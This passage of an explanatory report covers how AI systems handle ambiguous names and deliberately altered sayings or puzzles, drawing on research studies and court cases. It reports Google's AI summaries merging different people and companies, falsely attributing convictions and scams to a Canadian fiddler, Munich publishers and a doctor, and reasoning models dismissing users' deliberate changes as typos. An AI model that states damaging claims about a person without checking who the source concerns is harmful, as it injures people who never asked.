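If A's score is three times B's, for example, the formula predicts that the model will choose A three times out of four. The correlation between the ranking by score and the ranking by number of mentions was 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Wikipedia views had a correlation of 0.76 with the number of mentions, so they are a reasonable substitute when comparing famous entities with obscure ones.

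However, combining the most-mentioned and least-mentioned entities makes it easy to get a high correlation, because a model only has to tell famous entities from obscure ones. The larger model's correlation was 0.51 among the most-mentioned entities alone and 0.31 among the least-mentioned. The correlation for Wikipedia views was even lower among the least-mentioned entities, at 0.10. The paper also concludes that the models' judgements match training data more closely than they match Wikipedia views, but it reports no correlation between the judgements and the views.

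These results make training data a very likely source of default readings, but the researchers didn't test ambiguous names. They removed alternative names that could mean something else, such as "us" for the United States. Their counts can therefore show how often the data mentions a carmaker under names that belong only to it, but not how often "Jaguar" by itself means the carmaker. To find that out, a person or another model would have to classify each mention of "Jaguar" by its meaning.

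### When none of the names is right

Models can also favour famous names when choosing from a list. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong answers were. In one version, the correct answer was "none of the above", and the other options were one very famous name and two obscure ones. The models chose "none of the above" only 11 per cent of the time and the famous name 34 per cent.

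The two obscure names must have received the remaining 55 per cent, or about 27 per cent each, so the famous name had only a modest advantage over each. The bigger problem was that the models seldom rejected all the names, though how often they did so differed greatly. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V2-Lite correctly chose "none of the above" 68.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 3.2 per cent.

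Other versions of the test give mixed evidence of a preference for famous answers. When all three wrong answers were more famous than the right one, Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly changed, from 44.9 to 45.5 per cent. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. With one very famous wrong answer and two moderately famous ones, the model's accuracy fell to 40.3 per cent.

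The results from the stronger commercial models are more convincing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3 per cent when the correct answer was the most famous option and 58.7 per cent when it was the least famous. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6 to 55.4 per cent. Both versions used the same questions, so the difference of about nine points came from the choice of wrong answers. The researchers didn't test these two models on the "none of the above" version.

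The options in this test were different names, rather than different things that share a name. But a chatbot that looks up "Jaguar" has a similar choice to make if the user means a local band and the search returns only the carmaker and the cat.

### Newer models and less famous bearers

More recent models can often identify the less famous bearer of a name when they have helpful context and a good list of candidates. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini passages containing an ambiguous name, along with up to 16 candidates from a search. When the candidates came from Wikipedia's search, the model scored 79.6 out of 100 on names that referred to their most famous bearer and 59.7 on names that referred to a less famous one. With a trained search tool, the scores were 84.8 and 83.8.

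Much of the original gap therefore came from the search. The researchers gave Wikipedia's search only the name, whereas the trained tool also used the surrounding text. The trained tool included the right overshadowed bearer in 95.4 per cent of its lists, compared with 82.5 per cent for Wikipedia's search.

Despite the near-equal scores, GPT-5.4-mini still favoured famous bearers. The trained tool found them less often (89.6 per cent) than the overshadowed ones, which lowered their score. Dividing each score by the share of lists that contained the right answer suggests that the model picked out about 95 per cent of the famous bearers available to it and 88 per cent of the overshadowed ones. The researchers also describe sports reports in which "England" meant the football team, but the model chose the country even though the team was among the candidates.

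Sometimes a model has no information about the less famous bearer of a name. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models to answer from memory about thousands of people, companies and tools, adding a role or affiliation to make clear which one they meant. On average, 40 per cent of the models could give a specific, correct fact about a working researcher, and only 12 per cent could for a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For such people, a clearer question isn't enough, and the system has to search or say that it lacks the information.

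An AI system can fail to recognise a person's name that merely resembles a company's. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested real names that differ by one letter from those of organisations, such as "Versache". In short passages where either a person or an organisation would make sense, GPT-5 recognised 59 per cent of them as people's names, compared with 97 per cent of common American first names. Using such a model to remove names from documents would leave many of these people identifiable.

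### Who benefits from a popularity default

If a request gives no clue to which meaning is intended, a system will make the fewest errors by choosing the one most users intend. Suppose 90 per cent of the people who ask about "Apple" mean the company. A system that always assumes the company will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. One that randomly chooses the company 90 per cent of the time will be wrong 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Asking every user which one they meant would avoid these errors but inconvenience the 90 per cent who meant the company.

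Some tests make this kind of default look worse than it is. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a "default entity trap", in which models assume the dominant meaning when the user wants another, such as the American version of something instead of the British one. The study tested models on 1,142 ambiguous questions with an average of 3.2 meanings each, using a simulated user who wanted each meaning in turn. GPT-5.4 satisfied this user without a wrong assumption or needless question in 31.8 per cent of conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 30.5 per cent.

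A model that always assumed the same meaning for a given question would score about 31 per cent (1 ÷ 3.2), however sensible its choice. The test gives every meaning equal weight, so it doesn't measure how many real users a default would satisfy. If 80 per cent of the people asking how many goals Ronaldo scored mean Cristiano Ronaldo, assuming that meaning would satisfy 80 per cent of them, but the test would count it as one success out of two.

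The case against defaulting to a name's most popular meaning is that the errors keep affecting the same people. A fruit grower who asks about Apple will get the company every time, and a researcher who shares a footballer's name may find that every answer about them describes the footballer or merges the two into one person. Average accuracy across all users hides this pattern. A default learned from training data may also be wrong for a particular service, such as a seed merchant's shopping assistant.

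As with idioms, the model should still drop the default when the request contains a clue to another meaning, such as a question about Boeing's date of birth. A test of a popularity default should therefore separately measure how many actual users it satisfies when the request gives no clue, and how often the model drops it when the request clearly points to the less famous bearer of the name.

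## People and companies mixed up in Google's AI Overviews

A system that summarises several web pages can combine facts about two people or companies and present them all as facts about one. This differs from a chatbot choosing the wrong person with a given name, because the chatbot usually still describes somebody who exists. In 2026 a Canadian musician and two Munich publishers took Google to court over AI Overviews that seem to have combined facts in this way, and the publishers won an injunction.

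An AI Overview is text that Google's search engine generates and often places above the ordinary results. Munich Regional Court I (2026) explains in its judgment on the publishers' case that the overview summarises results the system treats as representative, with icons that open links to the pages behind each passage. LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin regional court's judgment in another case against Google, notes that the system writes a new text for every query, so the same search may produce a different answer the next time.

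### How two people become one

Suppose a user searches for David Miller, and the system retrieves one page about the cricketer and another about the former mayor of Toronto. It might answer with the wrong man's biography, or it might merge the two men and write that David Miller ran Toronto before he played cricket for South Africa, which is true of nobody. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this merging "entity conflation".

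Checking each fact separately wouldn't reveal the error, because one page states that David Miller was mayor and the other states that he plays cricket. The mistake is assuming that both pages are about the same man.

This can happen even when the user's request is clear, as it usually is when somebody types a musician's full name. The ambiguity is in the retrieved pages, and the system has to work out whom each page is about before it can combine them. Polat and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini did a similar job fairly well, but they gave it a list of candidates. A system that summarizes search results may have to detect that two pages are about different people without such a list.

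### The false summary about Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who has won several Juno awards for Canadian music. He was due to play at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. Shortly before the concert, the First Nation confronted him with an AI Overview and cancelled the show, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). The overview falsely listed convictions for crimes including sexual assault and internet luring. In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac recalls a message from the chief saying the community couldn't have him there because of his criminal past.

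The false convictions appeared in a summary of MacIsaac's own life and career, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, so the system had apparently added another man's crimes to a biography of the right musician.

The First Nation later apologised publicly. Google Canada said in a December statement that it often changes its AI summaries to show the most "helpful" information and uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve the system. In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for $1.5 million. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, a Canadian Press report from May, quotes his claim that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that an overview could be untrue. MacIsaac also complained that Google had neither apologised nor admitted that the statements were false.

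The lawsuit ended on 29 July 2026 without a court testing the claims, and the notice of discontinuance gave no reasons, as Ridder (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. Most of what the public knows about the overview comes from MacIsaac, although the cancelled concert and the apology support his account.

News outlets disagree about the other man's name. New Hit Singles' *Canadian musician’s show cancelled after AI wrongly labels him a sex offender* gives him "the same name" as MacIsaac. The Canadian Press report in Narcity is more specific. In interviews, MacIsaac said the false claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, places this man in Newfoundland. The better evidence therefore suggests that the two shared only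 a surname.

If the two men shared only a surname, comparing their first names should have been enough to tell them apart. The mix-up may have happened because news reports often give a full name once and only the surname after that. A passage from the middle of an article about the other man might just say "MacIsaac", and a system that defaults to the best-known person with that name would then attribute the other man's crimes to the fiddler.

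### The Munich publishers

The larger of the two Munich publishers has 12 imprints and sells their publications through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When users typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam".

LG München I (2026), the official German text of the judgment, reproduces two overviews that this search produced in January 2026. The first begins with "Yes" and says that Verlagshaus24 is known for dubious business practices. It then describes subscription traps and frequent name changes, and ends with advice for customers. The second, produced six days later, gives "Medienverlag24" as another name for Verlagshaus24 and mentions unexpected bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls.

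Both overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about another business. The article didn't mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them with the companies in the overviews. The publishers supplied an affidavit saying there was no connection, and Google offered no evidence of one.

The judgment doesn't explain why the system linked the companies. Their names may have contributed, since *Verlagshaus* means "publishing house", *Medienverlag* means "media publisher", and both names end in 24. The word "scam" in the search probably contributed too. Unlike the seed catalogue in a request for the Bean, it doesn't help to identify what the user means. Somebody who types "scam" after a shop's name wants to know whether that shop is honest. But the word favours pages about scams, and if none of those is about the shop, the search may return pages about a company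 with a similar name.

Some of the material may have been about the right company. Google submitted reviews in which the publisher's customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service. The court replied that these reviews neither proved the overview's claims nor described subscription traps. If the system combined real complaints about the publisher with a warning about someone else, the mixture would have been more convincing than the warning alone.

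### Whose statement an overview is

The publishers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, then asked for more information on 24 February. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, but some later searches gave overviews with a warning not to confuse the company with the dubious one.

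On 28 May 2026 the court granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted (case 26 O 869/26). Google may not repeat the claims about scams, subscription traps or links to the other companies, and risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it does. The court refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector. It considered this claim less damaging, so the publisher had to prove it was false, and it hadn't.

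The main dispute was about whose statement an overview is. Google argued that it only displays information from other websites, as any search engine does. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already ruled that a search engine operator normally has to act only when somebody points out an obvious violation. It reasoned that nobody could find anything on the internet without search engines, and that operators can't check every page they list.

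Munich Regional Court I held that neither reason applies to overviews:

- Users can find pages through the ordinary links, so they don't need an overview.
- Google can check an overview by comparing it with the pages it summarises, without contacting the people who wrote them.

The court also noted that the overviews had their own structure and contained claims found on none of the linked pages, so it treated them as Google's own statements. Otherwise, the publishers might have had nobody to hold responsible. They couldn't sue the law firm, for instance, because its article contained no accusations against them.

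Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared overviews with newspaper headlines, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article underneath corrects the impression. It added that overviews would be little use if people had to verify every one. Finally, Google objected that the false texts no longer appeared. The court answered that the system might generate them again and that Google hadn't given a binding promise to prevent this.

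The injunction is provisional. Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). A few days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin court ruled in Google's favour in a trademark case about cheap alternatives to branded perfumes. *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two rulings needn't conflict, because the Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and the Munich ones went beyond them. On that view, texts that mix up people or companies will usually be treated like the Munich ones, since none of the source pages makes the combined claim.

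### Mix-ups without a shared name

A second German court has since followed the Munich reasoning. On 24 September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court issued an injunction (8 O 268/26) over answers in AI Mode, a separate part of Google Search in which the AI writes longer replies. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had recently left a post as professor and head physician at a university hospital. When somebody searched for his name with the German word for suspension from duty, AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

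The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help either. The court found that Google could easily have checked the claim. The judges wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have labeled the statements false.

Pfitzer doesn't say that the two professors share a name. Both had left university posts, and the search was about a suspension, so the system may have matched them by their circumstances. A method that only looked for people with the same name could miss this kind of mix-up.

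An American case may be another example. James Keene, an author whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that overviews in May 2025 described him as sentenced to life for murdering three women. He also alleges that an answer about his net worth included the statement that his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity". The series is about Keene's attempt to get a confession from a fellow prisoner, a suspected serial killer, so the system may have confused the two men, but this is only a guess.

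Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users wouldn't take an overview as fact because it comes with disclaimers, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In September the judge let part of the case continue. The parties dispute whether a disclaimer appeared at all, according to Bot Mutiny, a small website that follows court filings. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October alleging that false statements continued until late September. He hasn't yet proved his allegations in court.

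### Harm to somebody who didn't ask

The person harmed by a misreading is usually the one who got the wrong answer, and they can ask again. Here, the First Nation got the false summary about MacIsaac, who hadn't asked Google anything. He lost the concert and said he was afraid to go on stage a few days later.

A reader who doesn't already know the person is unlikely to notice the error, as with a biography of the wrong David Miller. Opening the linked sources may not help. In the Munich case, a reader could have opened the law firm's article and seen that it didn't mention the publisher. But a reader who opened an article about a convicted man called MacIsaac might have taken it as confirmation.

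The people affected may never find out. MacIsaac heard about the overview from the First Nation, and the doctor heard from a colleague. An organiser who simply booked another musician would have told nobody why, so the cases that reach court are probably a small share of the total. Searching for one's own name isn't a reliable check, because the next user may see different text.

An overview appears without any conversation, so users aren't asked which person or company they mean. However, a clarifying question wouldn't necessarily have prevented these errors, because the system can know whom the user means and still misjudge whom a web page is about. The First Nation would presumably have answered that it meant the fiddler, and the system might still have attributed the other man's convictions to him.

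Average accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 were correct 91 per cent of the time. Such a figure counts a wrong opening time and a false claim that someone was convicted of sexual assault as one error each.

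### What a summary could do instead

The most direct remedy is to sort the retrieved pages by person or company before summarising them. The system could compare full names, occupations, places and dates, and use only the pages that match the person or company in the request. Pages about a fiddler from Cape Breton and pages about a man from Newfoundland with a different first name should end up in separate groups. The later Munich overviews correctly separated the two companies, which suggests that Google's system can sometimes do this already.

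Sorting takes extra processing for every search, and it can also mistake one person for two. If someone has changed their surname or career, the summary may leave out part of their life. Strict sorting could also help a dishonest company that keeps changing its name, which the overview wrongly accused the publisher of doing.

A note telling readers not to confuse MacIsaac with the other man would put MacIsaac's name next to crimes he had nothing to do with. People who only wanted to read about a musician would also learn about another man's record. For an ordinary search, it seems better to leave the other man out. The note is more useful when the search includes the accusation, as it did with Verlagshaus24 and "scam".

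A simpler check is whether the cited page names the person or company. This would have caught the claims that the Munich overviews took from the law firm's article. It might not have helped MacIsaac, whose surname presumably appeared in the articles about the other man. Applying a strict version of this check to everything would also remove many correct answers. Oumi found that the linked pages didn't support 56 per cent of the correct answers, or about half of all answers (0.91 × 0.56 ≈ 0.51). Limiting the check to damaging claims about people and companies would avoid most of that loss.

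Google could also act faster on complaints. The Munich court thought a provider should compare a disputed overview with its sources once somebody objects, even if the violation isn't obvious. Checking takes staff time, and some people will use complaints to try to hide real convictions. A correction also comes too late if an organiser has already cancelled a concert.

For serious claims, the system could say nothing until it has confirmed the person's identity. How sure it should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a page about a crime concerns the person in the request, H the harm of accusing the wrong person, and B the loss to readers if the summary omits a true conviction. Including the claim is worthwhile only if:

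p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a false accusation is 50 times as bad as an omission, p has to be above 50 ÷ 51, or about 98 per cent. A shared surname and region give a probability far below that. A company might set the threshold too low because readers, who bear the loss B, can complain about a missing fact, while the person who suffers H may not know that the summary exists. A company that judges its summaries by user satisfaction will tend to underestimate H.

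A summary that withholds a true accusation could give false reassurance. A school checking a sports coach, for example, has good reason to want to know about a conviction for luring children. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by a law firm, warns that holding providers responsible for every generated answer could encourage them to restrict too much. A summary could reduce the risk of false reassurance by stating that it doesn't cover criminal records and directing the reader to the ordinary search results. The school would then have to open the articles and work out whether they were about the same person.

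## Sayings and puzzles that the user has changed on purpose

Users sometimes change a familiar saying or puzzle on purpose. A comedian may want a proverb with a new ending, and a teacher may alter a famous riddle so that pupils can't look up the answer. The system then has to respond to the words the user wrote, even though they closely resemble a more familiar version. But people also change phrases by accident, and few users want a system to take every typing error literally.

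### A saying with a different ending

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks that language models get worse at as they get larger. In one of the 11 winning entries, Memo Trap, a model has to end a famous saying with a different word. A typical prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and then gives the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". The answer counts as correct if the model gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". There are 936 prompts, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

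People who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with the official answer every time. Most families of models did steadily worse as they grew, and GPT-4 scored below 50 per cent, worse than any of the GPT-3 models. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training when it conflicts with the prompt. They also note a weakness in the test, since a model that chose "fonder" might have gone on to write something like "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy", which obeys the instruction.

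The decline partly reversed in the largest model tested. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of Google's PaLM model, which scored 54.6, 33.5, 31.0 and 40.2 per cent, from smallest to largest. The largest model scored 65.9 per cent when the prompt included a similar problem with its answer, and 82.5 per cent when the example also showed the reasoning step by step. In that last version the model wrote out its answer instead of choosing between two, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

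Later models can reason at length before answering, which usually helps with this task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini became more accurate on Memo Trap as they reasoned for longer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate with extended reasoning than without it, but reasoning for longer did not lower its accuracy further.

Resisting Correction, another winning entry in the contest, tests whether models follow an instruction to repeat a sentence exactly, including mistakes the user wants to keep, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models were more likely to correct the spelling. This tendency was stronger in some models with extra training in following instructions.

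### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the story makes sense without a trick. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each.

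The models answered 84.9 per cent of the original riddles correctly and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. A hundred adults scored 50.5 per cent on the originals and 80.5 per cent on the altered versions. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there, much as models often read idioms figuratively when the passage uses them literally. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the results don't show how well they would do with it.

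Many of the altered riddles still end by asking how this is possible, which may have misled the models by suggesting that something surprising has happened. The people saw the same wording and mostly gave the plain answer, but the researchers had excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle. The models knew many of the riddles well, and some could continue a riddle almost word for word from the first 40 per cent of its text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly. People who knew the originals by heart might also make more of these errors.

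Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether familiar wording causes the errors in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and proving this takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, the same as the number of yellow ones, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

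On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 93.8 per cent on the originals to 62.9 on the altered puzzles, and o3's fell from 87.6 to 74.2. The researchers then rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, for instance turning the chameleons into supporters of three football clubs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models that did all three versions.

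| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher when the setting was new, so they could solve some of these problems but failed when the wording resembled a famous puzzle. The same fault can occur even when the answer is correct. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the altered chameleons could all become one colour, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and missed that the purple and yellow ones could simply pair off.

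### Whether the models suspect a typing error

A model that answers the original puzzle instead of the altered one may have assumed that the user made a mistake. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) considered this possibility in *Recitation over Reasoning* when they built RoR-Bench, a set of simple problems in Chinese and altered versions of them. In one problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

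o1 scored 86.1 per cent on the original versions of the 158 text problems and 29.9 per cent on the altered versions. When the researchers added a note saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning, its score on the altered versions rose to 41.0 per cent. The models may sometimes treat the changes as typing errors, but the note recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

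Pictures give further evidence, because an extra leg on an animal can't be a typing error. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five models to count the legs in pictures edited to show birds with three legs and mammals with five. The models were right only 2.12 per cent of the time on average. They did almost as badly with mammals as with birds, whose legs are thin and easy to miss.

Some models flag the change as a possible mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One is based on the rabbit-breeding problem that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, but the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and solved the usual problem. Another puzzle came with a statement that it was not the Tower of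 Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the statement as a typo.

Jang and colleagues also compared models with extended reasoning switched on and off. They counted only attempts in which another model judged that the early reasoning reflected the altered condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-235B was right 74 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 38 per cent with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80 to 66 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 70 per cent. These models often noted the change but dismissed it later in their reasoning.

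Malek and colleagues found instead that reasoning models tended to do better on altered puzzles. But they mostly compared different models, which may also differ in size and training. The results for Qwen and Claude are better evidence about the effect of reasoning, because each model is compared with itself. Even so, the effect depends on the model and the task, since longer reasoning helped o3 with Memo Trap.

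### How people recognise slips

People also have to decide whether a strange sentence is what the speaker meant. Edward Gibson and colleagues proposed an influential account of how they do this in 2013. It treats communication as a noisy channel, in which a sentence may change between the speaker's mind and the listener's. The speaker may misspeak, the writer may mistype, or a café may be too loud. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the formula:

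P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule again, with the perceived sentence as the clue. P(intended) is how likely somebody is to want to say a particular thing, and P(perceived | intended) is how likely that message is to reach the listener as the sentence they received. If the intended and perceived sentences differ, P(perceived | intended) is the probability of the slip that would turn the first into the second.

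*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* uses the example "The mother gave the candle the daughter". The literal reading, in which the candle receives the daughter, assumes no mistake by the writer, but hardly anybody would want to say that. The writer could also have left out "to" or swapped the two nouns. Those mistakes are uncommon, but they are far more likely than someone intending the literal meaning, so readers often conclude that the daughter received the candle.

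The best guess at what a writer meant also depends on which slips people make most often. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* uses the sentence "The gift for the children are under the bed." The writer may have meant one gift and used the wrong verb, or meant several gifts and left off an "s". If people more often match the verb to the nearest noun than drop an "s", one gift is the better guess.

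The account also predicts that people will correct messages more when there is more noise and less when strange ones are common. *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* supports the first prediction. With more background noise, listeners more often reported a word that fitted the sentence instead of the similar-sounding one they had heard.

Not all researchers accept that people understand sentences this way. Many people get the roles wrong in "The dog was bitten by the man", even though the sentence is grammatical. Some researchers think these people misunderstand the sentence, while others think they understand it but make a mistake later, when answering questions about it. The formula is useful for an AI system even if people don't think this way, because it separates how odd a meaning is from how easily a slip could have produced the words.

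Some changes to puzzles are easier to mistake for typos than others. In the Chinese problem about the cars, a single character separates "towards each other" from "away from each other", and asking when the cars will meet makes sense only for the first. A teacher who saw the altered version on a worksheet might reasonably suspect a misprint. But a user is very unlikely to type "permanently infertile" by accident, or to add a sentence by accident saying that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that calls those changes typos greatly overestimates the chance of a slip.

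### The White Horse and the straight tower

Suppose a user asks an image generator to "draw the White Horse with a flag on its roof". The user may mean a pub, since many English pubs are called the White Horse and a pub has a roof, unlike a real horse or the chalk horse at Uffington in England. The user may also have meant the White House, which flies a flag from its roof and differs from "White Horse" by one letter. A spelling checker wouldn't catch that typo, because "horse" is a word.

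In an invented example, 10,000 of the generator's users want the White House with a flag on its roof, and one in 500 of them types "Horse" by mistake. Another 30 users want a pub called the White Horse with a flag on its roof, and they all type the name correctly.

- White House, mistyped: 10,000 × 1/500 = 20
- Pub, typed correctly: 30
- P(White House | "White Horse") = 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 0.4

The pub is slightly more likely, although far more people want the White House. If the users were typing on phones and one in 100 made the mistake, there would be 100 slips, and the probability that the user means the White House would rise to about 0.77. An earlier message about Washington would raise it further, and one about a village in Oxfordshire would lower it.

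"Draw the Leaning Tower of Pisa standing straight" is the easier case, although it looks more contradictory. "Leaning Tower of Pisa" is a name, and it still refers to the same building when someone imagines that building upright. No ordinary slip would add "standing straight" to the request. Even if only one person in 10,000 who asks for the tower wants it upright, that is much more likely than someone typing those two words by accident. A user might want the picture for a joke, or to show how the tower would have looked on firmer ground.

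The system should therefore draw the tower upright. This may be hard for an image generator trained on thousands of photos of it leaning, just as Parti kept drawing astronomical stars when the prompt asked for a film star. If the tower still leans, the system should treat the picture as a failure to follow the request, however realistic it looks.

### When to correct the user

The system has to judge each request separately, because a general instruction to take everything literally is a poor solution. The note that Yan and colleagues added raised most models' scores on the altered problems, usually by less than ten points, but every model still got most of them wrong. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9 to 44.4 per cent. Some models became so strict that, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness instead of answering.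 Limiting how long a model can reason has a similar drawback. When Jang and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B's reasoning, its score on altered competition problems rose from 29.6 to 51.5 per cent, but its score on the originals fell from 72.8 to 28.7 per cent.

An AI system should follow the user's wording when that wording would be an unlikely mistake, as with the upright tower. The same applies when the user has announced the change. In Memo Trap, for example, the instruction is to end a saying with "heavy", so the word is almost certainly intended.

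Silent correction is best for slips that leave no real doubt about what the user wants. Someone who asks for a picture of the "Eifel Tower" wants the Eiffel Tower, and a remark about the spelling would only irritate them. But when the exact wording matters, such as when copying a quotation or transcribing a letter, the system should keep the misspelling, as in Resisting Correction, and can point it out separately.

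The system should mention a correction when it changes the result and the user might have meant the original words. This matters most when the user couldn't otherwise tell. Someone who asks for the White Horse and gets a picture of the White House will see what happened. But someone who asks when the two cars driving apart will meet, and is told "after about 2 hours and 18 minutes", can't tell that the system has reversed one car's direction. It would be better to say that cars driving apart never meet, and to add the time for cars driving towards each other in case the user meant that.

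If a user asks for a picture of the White Horse and there is a 0.4 probability that they meant the White House, the system could draw the pub and add a note saying it assumed the user meant a pub. The note takes a few seconds to read and lets a user who mistyped see why the picture is wrong. People would soon stop reading these notes if every picture had one, so the system should save them for cases of real doubt.

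A system should also consider the user and the input method when deciding how readily to correct unusual wording. Speech recognition in a noisy car produces more errors than careful typing, so an odd word there is more likely to be a mistake. But someone who has spent the last half hour inventing false proverbs probably means the next strange one too.

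## Whether to answer, ask or list the readings of an ambiguous question

Two American football players, a father and his son, are called Clay Matthews. If a user asks how many sacks (tackles on the quarterback) Clay Matthews made in his career, the right answer is 69.5 for the father and 91.5 for the son. A system can answer for the player it thinks the user means, ask which one they mean, or give both totals.

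*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) studied 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, so that each version had a single reading. More than half of the questions in the test set had several valid answers.

Shared names cause only part of this ambiguity. In a sample of 100 questions, 23 were unclear about which person, place or thing the user meant, and 39 about which event. The first Harry Potter film, for instance, "came out" on 4 November 2001 if the user means the London premiere and on 16 November if they mean its release in cinemas. Hardly anyone would notice that ambiguity from the question alone, and the workers often discovered such cases only while looking for the answer. A system may therefore have to start answering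 before it can tell that the question needs clarifying.

Min and colleagues wanted systems to list every answer with the reading it belongs to, because a list settles the search without the delay of a clarifying question. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) uses *AmbigQA* for the opposite approach. It pairs 5,653 ambiguous questions with clarifying questions that a language model drafted and people corrected where necessary.

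### Models that notice ambiguity and answer anyway

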